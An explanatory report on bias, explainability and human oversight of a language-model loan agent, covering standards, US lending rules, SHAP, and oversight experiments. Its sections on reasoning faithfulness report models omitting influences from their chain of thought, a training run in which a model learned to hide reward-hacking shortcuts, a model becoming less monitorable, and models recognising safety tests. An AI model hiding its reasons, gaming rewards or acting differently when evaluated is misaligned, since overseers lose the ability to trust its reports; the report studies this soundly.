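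Their finding is good news, but it doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran used short, plain prompts and the gaps in the earlier study appeared only when the prompts included realistic detail. Newer models may no longer have that weakness, or it may still appear when a bank adds its own instructions. Vohra and Ravikiran also acknowledge that their ranking test for lending was too imprecise to rule out a small penalty.

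Most of these studies use American names and categories, and results elsewhere are no more consistent. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reviews research on India, where one study found that models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often. Another study swapped names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect of gender, caste or region. The bank would do best to treat a published result as a reason to run a particular test on its own agent, not as a prediction of what the test will find.

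### What do the standards on bias cover?

The international committee's technical specification on bias, ISO/IEC TS 12791, covers little of this. According to *Standardised bias?*, the specification's full title limits it to "classification and regression machine learning tasks", which means sorting cases into categories and predicting numbers. An older technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24027, describes ways to measure bias in decisions that people make with the help of AI, and CEN (2023) adopted it in Europe.

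The bank can still get some use out of these documents by dividing the agent's work into smaller questions. Deciding whether a deposit is foreign or a tax return is missing is a classification, like the decision to approve or decline, so the bank could measure error rates for each group at each of these steps. It would need other methods to assess the tone of a letter or to detect a fault that appears only when the steps run together.

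The European draft, prEN 18283, is more ambitious. According to the summary in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, it is meant to provide concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, including bias that comes from the data or the design of the algorithm and bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".

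That phrase could matter a lot. It makes sense for a provider to state its norm, but the provider and the bank both have an interest in choosing one that their system already meets. If the specification covers only equal treatment of identical files, for example, nobody may have to look for large differences in approval rates. The final text could prevent this by requiring a minimum set of measures, though the committee would then have to take a position on what counts as discrimination.

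### Which differences count as bias?

In the United States, that question has become a political dispute. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which means using a rule that looks neutral but harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, if the loan agent rejects everyone with less than three years of tax returns, it applies the same rule to all applicants but may exclude recent immigrants far more often than others.

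Until 2026, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending, covered both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. The language on disparate impact, known as the "effects test", dated from 1977. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes these rules, removed that language and added a statement that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims, effective 21 July. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

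The bureau argues that the Act lacks the wording that supports disparate-impact claims under some other anti-discrimination laws, according to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) objects that the new reading contradicts 50 years of consistent positions in Congress, the courts and the agencies, and describes the change as part of a government-wide effort that began with an executive order in April 2025. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the bureau received roughly 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed. Courts may not accept the bureau's reading, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes, so a bank can't safely assume that the question is settled.

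There are serious arguments on both sides apart from the wording of the Act. Unequal results do not prove that a lender did anything wrong. The score in the earlier table is equally reliable for both groups but still results in far fewer approvals for group B. A lender who had to equalise approvals might end up applying different standards to different groups, which equal treatment forbids. But a test based on intent works poorly for software, because a language model can disadvantage people through their neighbourhood or the script of their customers' names without anyone at the bank intending or knowing it. Checking the results often reveals such a problem.

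The test the bank needs depends on the choice of norm. Comparing approval rates among real applicants measures impact. Swapping the name on a single file measures treatment, and would count an advantage for Black applicants as bias just as much as an advantage for white applicants. Gao and colleagues likewise regard an advantage for either group as unfair in the newer models they studied.

It is less clear whether a failed name test would amount to intentional discrimination. The bank did not tell the agent to take names into account, but its defence would be weaker if it saw the result and kept using the agent. An emphasis on intent could therefore discourage banks from testing at all. Supervisors could reduce that disincentive by counting a well-run test and a prompt correction in a bank's favour.

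The federal government also uses "bias" in another sense. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to be kept out. Supporters can reasonably say that a public agency should not use a model that pushes a political view on citizens. But people disagree about what a neutral answer is, and buyers may disagree about whether a developer's effort to reduce racial gaps is a correction or ideology.

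The order applies to federal purchases, not to a private bank, although the bank may use the same model as a federal agency. A test of political neutrality would also examine different behaviour, such as whether a model describes two parties' tax policies equally fairly. A model could pass that test and still ask applicants with Arabic-speaking customers for more paperwork.

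## Can a language model's decision be explained?

A bias test can show that the loan agent treats one group worse than another, but not why it recommended refusing the carpenter. The agent can generate a reason, but researchers have repeatedly found cases where a model's stated reason differed from what produced its answer.

### Who needs the explanation?

The carpenter can use a few specific facts about his own file to work out whether the bank made a mistake he can correct, whether he could get the loan by paying something off, and whether he has grounds to complain. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, suggests telling people like him what change would have reversed the decision. In this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, a lender might write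 that it would have approved a mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15 per cent lower.

The bank's validator needs to know how the agent behaves across thousands of files, rather than in a single refusal, and whether it relies on something irrelevant, such as spelling mistakes in the application. A supervisor wants to know whether the bank understands the agent well enough to control it, and may compare a sample of refusal letters with the files behind them. The OCC lists explainability among its risk factors, so a poor answer could bring closer scrutiny. An engineer fixing a fault needs to find the page, instruction or tool result that caused the error, and can use a technical log that the carpenter would not understand.

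No single explanation can serve all four. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so an explanation for the carpenter has to leave most things out. It can still be faithful if it keeps the reasons that mattered most.

### What must a lender tell the applicant?

In the United States, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, which in effect requires a faithful explanation. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and according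 to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

With a credit score, the bank can meet this duty fairly easily. It can compare the points the carpenter received for each factor with the average for applicants who just passed, and report the factors on which he fell furthest behind. The loan agent awards no points, so the bank can't make this comparison. If the agent's letter cites the carpenter's debts when an old late payment decided the recommendation, the bank has unknowingly given him an inaccurate reason.

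A dispute over a phone contract has settled part of the question in the European Union. An Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. An Austrian court found that the agency had not provided it (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025).

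The case then went to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), which ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The agency has to describe the procedure and principles it applied so that she can understand which of her personal data it used. If it believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must tell a court or authority, which weighs the competing interests (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025). The judges did not think a complex formula would be enough. They suggested that an agency could instead tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

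This right concerns automated decisions, so it may not apply if a loan officer makes the decision. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision when lenders rely heavily on it. If a bank's officers nearly always follow the loan agent's recommendation, that recommendation could also count as an automated decision.

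Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. Someone who is significantly affected by such a decision, and believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which the Digital Omnibus postponed to December 2027 for credit, so the carpenter probably can't rely on it before then. None of these laws sets a method for checking that an explanation is true.

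### How Shapley values divide a score

Banks often try to explain a conventional model's decisions with Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the gains of a joint effort among the people involved. A method called SHAP applies the idea to predictions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which SHAP was among the techniques that UK financial firms used most.

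Suppose a model scores the carpenter on his income and debts, and a higher score is better. The score is 0.50 with neither fact, 0.60 with income alone, 0.40 with debts alone, and 0.45 with both. The effect of each fact depends on whether the model already has the other, so the method adds the facts in both orders and averages each fact's effect.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debts |
|---|---|---|
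| Income first | 0.50 to 0.60: +0.10 | 0.60 to 0.45: −0.15 |
| Debts first | 0.40 to 0.45: +0.05 | 0.50 to 0.40: −0.10 |
| Average | **+0.075** | **−0.125** |

The two averages add up to −0.05, the difference between the carpenter's score and the starting point. If he needed 0.50 for the loan, the bank could name his debts as the principal reason for refusing him.

With more than two features, the method averages over every possible order. If v(S) is the score when the model has only the set of features S, and n is the number of features, the value of feature i is:

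φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Even here, the bank has to make choices. Most models can't run without an income, so the bank usually represents "no income" by filling in other people's incomes. The carpenter's result depends on whether the bank uses all applicants or only those it approved. He also can't work out from a value of −0.125 how much debt to pay off. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn more generally that such techniques can misrepresent the model, and that small changes in the data can produce very different explanations.

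### From two features to thousands of words

The carpenter's application, tax return and bank statements might come to 5,000 words. Two features have four possible combinations and twenty have about a million, but the number of combinations for 5,000 words has more than 1,500 digits. Software can estimate the values from a sample of combinations, so the amount of computation is not the main obstacle.

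The main obstacle is that words depend on each other. In "he has never missed a payment", deleting "never" reverses the meaning, and deleting "payment" leaves a fragment. The method would still assign a number to each word, so the carpenter would receive thousands of tiny numbers that even the validator would struggle to turn into a reason.

Shapley values are also hard to apply to the agent's output, because they divide up a number and the agent writes text. Engineers can instead divide up the probability that the model's next word is "decline". But if the agent writes out its reasoning first, that probability will mostly depend on the last sentence of the reasoning, which may already contain the decision to decline. The attribution would then be correct but would explain almost nothing about why the agent reached that decision.

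The method is more useful to the bank if each document is treated as one feature. Six documents have 64 combinations, and running each combination twenty times to average out the agent's variation takes 1,280 runs. The results could show the validator that bank statements influence refusals more than tax returns do. The bank should replace the carpenter's tax return with a typical one rather than remove it, because removing it would mainly measure how the agent reacts to a missing document.

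A simpler test for a single refusal is to change one fact and run the agent again. If the letter gives the carpenter's debts as the reason, the bank can halve them everywhere they appear in the file and see whether the recommendation changes over, say, fifty runs. If it does, the debts mattered, but if it doesn't, the letter may still be accurate, because the carpenter may have had two problems that were each serious enough for a refusal. The test therefore confirms a reason more easily than it refutes one, but it doesn't require access to the inside of the model.

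### Does written reasoning give the real reasons?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. This text is at best a partial explanation of the answer. It influences the answer, because the model processes it before writing the answer, but the model also does a great deal of computation that never appears in the text.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint that pointed to one answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did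 so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not show that an explanation is complete.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on twelve models whose weights anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

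Much of the apparent improvement in acknowledging hints may come from changes in the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's version, against 39 per cent a year earlier. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Scores also depended on the marking method. A second procedure, which accepted certain key phrases as acknowledgement, gave 82.6 per cent overall. For the hint about the professor, it gave 97.3 per cent, while a judge that checked whether the reasoning relied on the hint gave 53.9 per cent. Models apparently often mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as their own conclusion.

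Models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases, but they acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation in only 35.5 per cent. Loan files contain many similar cues, such as an officer's note that the bank turned the carpenter down last year. On this evidence, such a note could influence the recommendation without appearing in the model's stated reasons.

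Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user sees. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Nobody had asked the models to list their influences in the answer, so the difference isn't evidence of concealment. But it suggests that the bank should keep the agent's reasoning, if the provider makes it available, and compare it with the letter. Some providers give customers only a summary of it.

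The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on ordinary questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions and justifying it both times. Models trained to reason did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. The bank could run a similar check by asking the agent, in separate runs, whether to approve the carpenter and whether to refuse him. If the agent answers yes both times and gives good reasons for each answer, the bank would have little basis for trusting either explanation.

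*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal activity of nine open models to estimate when each model reached its answer, and compared this with the written reasoning. The models often kept writing out reasoning after the answer had formed internally. This is not necessarily deceptive, since a loan officer may also decide on page two and then check the rest of the file. But the later paragraphs may justify the decision rather than cause it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers who use written reasoning as evidence test whether it is faithful and report the result, and banks would do well to adopt the same rule.

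### How training can make the reasoning less informative

Developers can make this problem worse by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run, not part of any commercial model, that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of earning a high mark without doing the task properly. The penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

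The model learned to mention shortcuts less often. According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

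One small run can't show how common this is in commercial models, but it is a warning for the bank. If the compliance team trains the loan agent never to mention an applicant's neighbourhood in its reasoning, the agent might learn to ignore the neighbourhood or to use it without saying so. Staff create the same risk without any training if they discard each run that mentions the neighbourhood and try again, because they will keep the runs that used it silently. It is safer to remove the neighbourhood from the file and test whether the results change.

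Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-6 Astra model was less "monitorable" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that observing it tells people less about its behaviour. The model card called the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast, a trade news site, attributes the change to a design that does more of the work in repeated internal steps and less in readable text. It also reports that the model's ability to control how it writes its reasoning rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent. A model with more of this control could more easily leave something out.

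Some researchers think the demand for faithfulness is too strict. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that for most practical purposes, reasoning doesn't have to reflect everything the model computes, as long as it helps people predict or detect particular behaviour, such as causing harm. This is a good argument for engineers, who would benefit from reading reasoning that reveals nine out of ten misread tax returns, even though it is incomplete. Such reasoning helps the carpenter much less, because he needs the reason for his own refusal and can't tell whether his case is one that the reasoning misses.

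### Tracing the computation inside the model

Researchers can try to trace what a model computes instead of relying on what it writes. In 2025 Anthropic published a method for doing this and tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a more readable replacement for parts of the model, made of components that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph of which components influenced which others on the way to the answer. They checked the graph by suppressing some of the components in the original model and seeing whether its output changed as predicted.

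One of their examples was the sum 36 + 59. The trace showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught at school, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

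The model's answer was right and its explanation described a valid method, but the trace showed that it had used a different one. The model probably learned to add through one process during training and learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe how they do it. A loan agent has also learned from many texts about why banks refuse loans. It could write a standard reason for refusing the carpenter whether or not that reason affected the decision.

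In another example, closer to the bank's problem, the researchers gave the model a calculation that it could not do unaided and mentioned the answer they had got. The model's written steps led to that answer, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested result to find an intermediate number that would fit. If an officer writes "looks like a decline to me" in the file, the loan agent might similarly work backwards to find reasons for declining.

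The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only part of the computation. It took a person a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, and the carpenter's file has thousands. The readable replacement may also work differently from the original model, so the researchers needed the extra checks.

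Anthropic later released tools that let outsiders trace the internal workings of some open models, and by late 2026 it was using evidence from inside its own models on a larger scale. Its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an automated investigator that examines the model's internal activity in transcripts of safety tests. A second model rates how strongly the evidence links an internal state to something Mythos 5.2 did. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the evidence suggested that Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice.

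In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that these figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Still, the approach is much more practical than drawing a complete graph by hand, because it looks for the answer to one question in many transcripts. A bank could ask whether the agent internally represents an applicant's ethnicity and whether this affects the recommendation. Karvonen and Marks did something similar for race and gender. To run such a test, however, the bank would have to use an open model or persuade the provider to do it.

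### Explainability in standards and supervisors' papers

The standards give the bank little help with any of this. ISO/IEC TS 6254, the international committee's specification on explainability, sets out the objectives different groups may have for explanations and the methods that may meet them over a system's life. This helps the bank decide that the carpenter needs a counterfactual and the validator needs an overview. But because the specification is guidance on choosing methods, it sets no minimum for how faithful an explanation must be, so the bank can't use it to show that the reasons in the agent's letters are true.

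Even the terms are unsettled. Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) listed a draft of TS 6254 in April 2024 with only "explainability" in its title, and the final version added "interpretability". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced it, but they note that NIST reverses the two meanings. A bank that asks a supplier for an "explainable" agent should therefore describe what it wants to receive.

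The draft European standard prEN 18229-2 will cover transparency. According to Portail Qualité, it began as part of a single project on trustworthy AI, which JTC 21 has since split into parts on logging, transparency and human oversight. The AI Act's transparency article mainly requires providers to give deployers enough information to interpret a system's output and use it properly. A standard for that article could require the software firm to tell the bank what the agent can and cannot explain, which would be useful in a contract.

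The draft standard prEN 18229-2 would not specify what the bank should write to the carpenter. Article 86 places the duty to explain the decision on the deployer, and that duty is not among the ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards. Full compliance with prEN 18229-2 would therefore not create a presumption that the bank's letters meet Article 86.

In the BIS paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's appealing explanation may not reflect how it reached its conclusion, and that firms may never know how a provider trained the model. They cite a UK survey in which half of the firms only partly understood the AI they used because they had bought it from others. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells firms to consider such a model unfit for purpose if they do not fully understand it. Taken literally, that rule would exclude almost every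 language model a bank could get from an outside provider.

They also point out that, under existing guidance, a model that nobody can explain usually gets a higher risk rating, which brings stricter demands for explanation that it is even less able to meet. They propose letting banks use a complex model that falls somewhat short on explainability if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would test often that the outputs stay stable, strengthen human oversight, and install automatic cut-offs that stop the model in unexpected conditions.

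This exception makes sense for a credit score, because a bank can show better performance by counting defaults. It is harder to apply to the loan agent, because there is no agreed way to measure whether its letters are better. The exception is also meant for models with a limited gap in explainability, and a bank may not know how large that gap is for a language model.

### Could tested reliability replace an explanation?

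The BIS proposal rests on a broader argument that people rely on many things they can't explain. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because they could see that patients fell asleep and usually woke up. Loan officers can't fully explain their own judgement either. A plausible but false explanation may also be worse than none, because it can falsely reassure people. On this view, the bank should spend its money on testing whether the agent makes good decisions and worry less about why it makes them.

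For the engineer and the validator, this is largely convincing. If thorough tests show that the agent reads 99.5 per cent of tax returns correctly, a partial graph of its internal computation adds little to the decision on whether to use it. But tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include, and a system can do well in them for a bad reason. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals gave those patients intensive care at once. Sending them home because the model rated them as low-risk would have been dangerous. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule, which a test on data from the same hospitals would have counted as accurate.

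The argument is weakest for the carpenter. He can't tell from the agent's 99.5 per cent reliability whether his file is one of the five in a thousand that it misread. He can only find out if the bank tells him what it relied on. If the letter gives his income as €14,000 and his tax return shows €41,000, he can spot the mistake immediately. The law also gives him a right to reasons, even if the agent performs well in tests.

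The trade-off may be smaller than it seems, because the bank doesn't have to let the language model make the decision. The agent could read the documents and fill in a fixed set of fields, such as income, debts and missed payments, citing the page for each figure. The bank would then base the recommendation on a conventional credit score, and the letter would list the factors that lowered it. Young describes a similar approach from research, in which a model translates a question into a small program that computes the answer, so the steps shown are the ones that produced it. The carpenter could check the figures against his own papers, and the bank could calculate the main reasons instead of asking the agent for them.

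This design gives up some of a language model's advantages. Unlike an agent that reads the carpenter's covering letter, a score with fixed fields can't take into account that he earned little last year because he broke his wrist, and that he has had a full order book since. Young notes that the approach doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning of this kind, which can't be reduced to a program. The bank could pass such cases to a loan officer, who would read the letter, decide and give her own reasons.

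## Does human supervision of AI agents work?

A loan officer can correct an AI agent only if she has time to read the file, can see what the agent did, and is willing to disagree with it. Under good conditions, people catch a machine's mistakes. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied lending decisions, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. But in experiments people often miss such mistakes, and approving many routine cases in a row makes them worse at catching them.

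### In the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" if they review and approve an output or action before it takes effect. For example, the loan agent might draft a refusal and wait for an officer to release it. A person is "on the loop" if they monitor an agent that acts by itself and have the authority and practical ability to intervene. For example, an officer might watch the day's letters go out and be able to stop the agent. The OCC uses both terms in these senses, according to Morrison Foerster.

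In European law, the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets as requiring a human in the loop. The AI Act instead requires "effective" oversight, which the paper interprets as a human on the loop. It argues that good monitoring may protect people better than merely having a person involved in every decision.

### What do Article 14 and the draft standard ask for?

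The AI Act's rule on oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the system or identify them for the deployer to carry out. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
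- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to give this work to competent, trained staff with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system, but not to be present. The bank could therefore let its agent send letters without prior approval, as long as an officer can step in effectively. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately. It sets no such rule for loans, and it does not specify how many of the agent's mistakes an officer should catch.

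The draft European standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is supposed to fill in the details. Its table of contents, in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards body DIN, lists three kinds of measure: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover how fast a person must react, what to do when nobody can intervene in real time, overloaded supervisors, and testing for automation bias. These are the right subjects to cover, because an agent can act faster than a supervisor can read.

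DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. If it progresses as fast as the quality management standard, it will reach the Official Journal in late July 2027, about four months before the high-risk rules apply to credit. The draft is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it is unlikely to set a pass mark for loan officers. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, has published practical recommendations for companies to use until the standards are ready.

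### Can an officer check everything?

Suppose the loan agent handles 100 applications a day and takes 20 actions on each, such as opening a document, ordering a report or writing to the applicant. Checking each of these 2,000 actions for 30 seconds would take an officer 16 hours and 40 minutes. The bank would need more than two officers working full time on these checks, and 30 seconds is hardly enough to compare one figure with a tax return. An officer who signs off on work she can't read may also take the blame for it later.

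The bank can't skip the checks just because the agent is usually right. If the steps are independent and each is correct with probability p, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ, which falls as n grows.

| Correct per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

At 99 per cent, about 18 of the day's 100 applications would contain at least one mistake.

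In practice, an agent's steps are not independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how agents keep a wrong result and reuse it, so that one error leads to several more. If agents get 99 per cent of steps right on average and mistakes cluster, more than 37 per cent of long tasks will finish without a mistake, but the others will contain several. Reusing a wrong result can also hide the original mistake. If the agent reads the carpenter's income as €14,000 instead of €41,000, the affordability calculation, the recommendation and the letter will all be consistent, and the error will be visible only by comparing them with the tax return.

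Many organisations limit the problem by keeping tasks short. The same paper cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent, one needed 39.2 per cent human review and the other 29.6 per cent. The bank therefore can't use a supplier's accuracy figure to work out how many officers it needs.

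Agents can also waste their supervisors' time with needless questions. The models in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) asked a person for clarification on 82 to 93 per cent of requests that were already clear. Answering dozens of such questions leaves an officer with less attention for important ones.

### Do people correct a machine's bad advice?

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would correct biased hiring recommendations. They gave 528 people in the United States a job description, five résumés and four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Four candidates had similar qualifications. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, which let the researchers exclude choices by people who weren't paying attention. Participants who chose three of the four qualified candidates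 had to favour one group.

Each participant did the task first without AI and then with three sets of recommendations: neutral, moderately biased and completely one-sided. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, but they based the moderate level on the bias they had measured in three real language models. The table shows the results for highly paid jobs, estimated from the 1,526 usable scenarios.

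| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the extreme bias only a little. Even participants who called the recommendations poor followed them to some extent. When the AI recommended no white candidates for these jobs, these participants were 44.6 per cent less likely to favour white candidates than without AI.

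This experiment may exaggerate how much a loan officer would defer. The participants came from an online panel, nobody's job was at stake, and the candidates were about equally good, so using the AI as a tiebreaker was not careless. But a bank also has many borderline applicants. An officer who defers to the agent on each of them can make individually reasonable decisions that add up to discrimination, and she won't see it in any single file.

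The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar experiment with professionals and real money. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. In the banking version, applicants had earlier received a small loan, tripled it through an investment, and decided how much to repay. The professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned the amount that one of their chosen applicants had repaid.

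One group decided alone. A second got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third got advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers warned this group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals chose the AI's preferred applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, even when it rated that applicant clearly higher. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the discriminatory AI turned it into a bias against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias based on nationality.

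Gaudeul and colleagues call this behaviour algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine. Wilson's participants, by contrast, followed the machine's recommendations closely. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Wilson's candidates were so similar that the recommendation was one of the few things that set them apart. The applicants in the European experiment differed in income, education and interview score, and the professionals had their own views on what mattered.

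In both experiments, the machine's bias still affected the final decisions. A bank therefore can't judge its oversight by how often officers override the agent, because an officer who overrides it in 45 per cent of cases may be rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice. In follow-up interviews, the European professionals asked for better guidance on when to override. They also tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so an officer may notice an unfair refusal and still let it through.

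The design of the form matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. If an officer can accept the agent's recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, the bank is encouraging her to accept it.

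### How do people supervise agents in practice?

A loan officer who supervises an agent has to check a series of actions as well as the final letter. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden flaws. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the participants felt confident while missing the hidden flaws because their generic checks were unlikely to expose them. A loan officer would make the same mistake by checking that the letter reads well and the sums add up, but not opening the tax return.

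Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual log of steps and summaries, they missed small but important errors. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A bank that only asked its officers whether they liked the display would therefore be misled about how much it improved their accuracy.

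Some of the most detailed data on everyday use come from Anthropic, which sells the agent in question, a programming tool called Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it work without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user interrupts.)

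Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. The company acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test, and that agents may be harder to supervise in fields such as finance.

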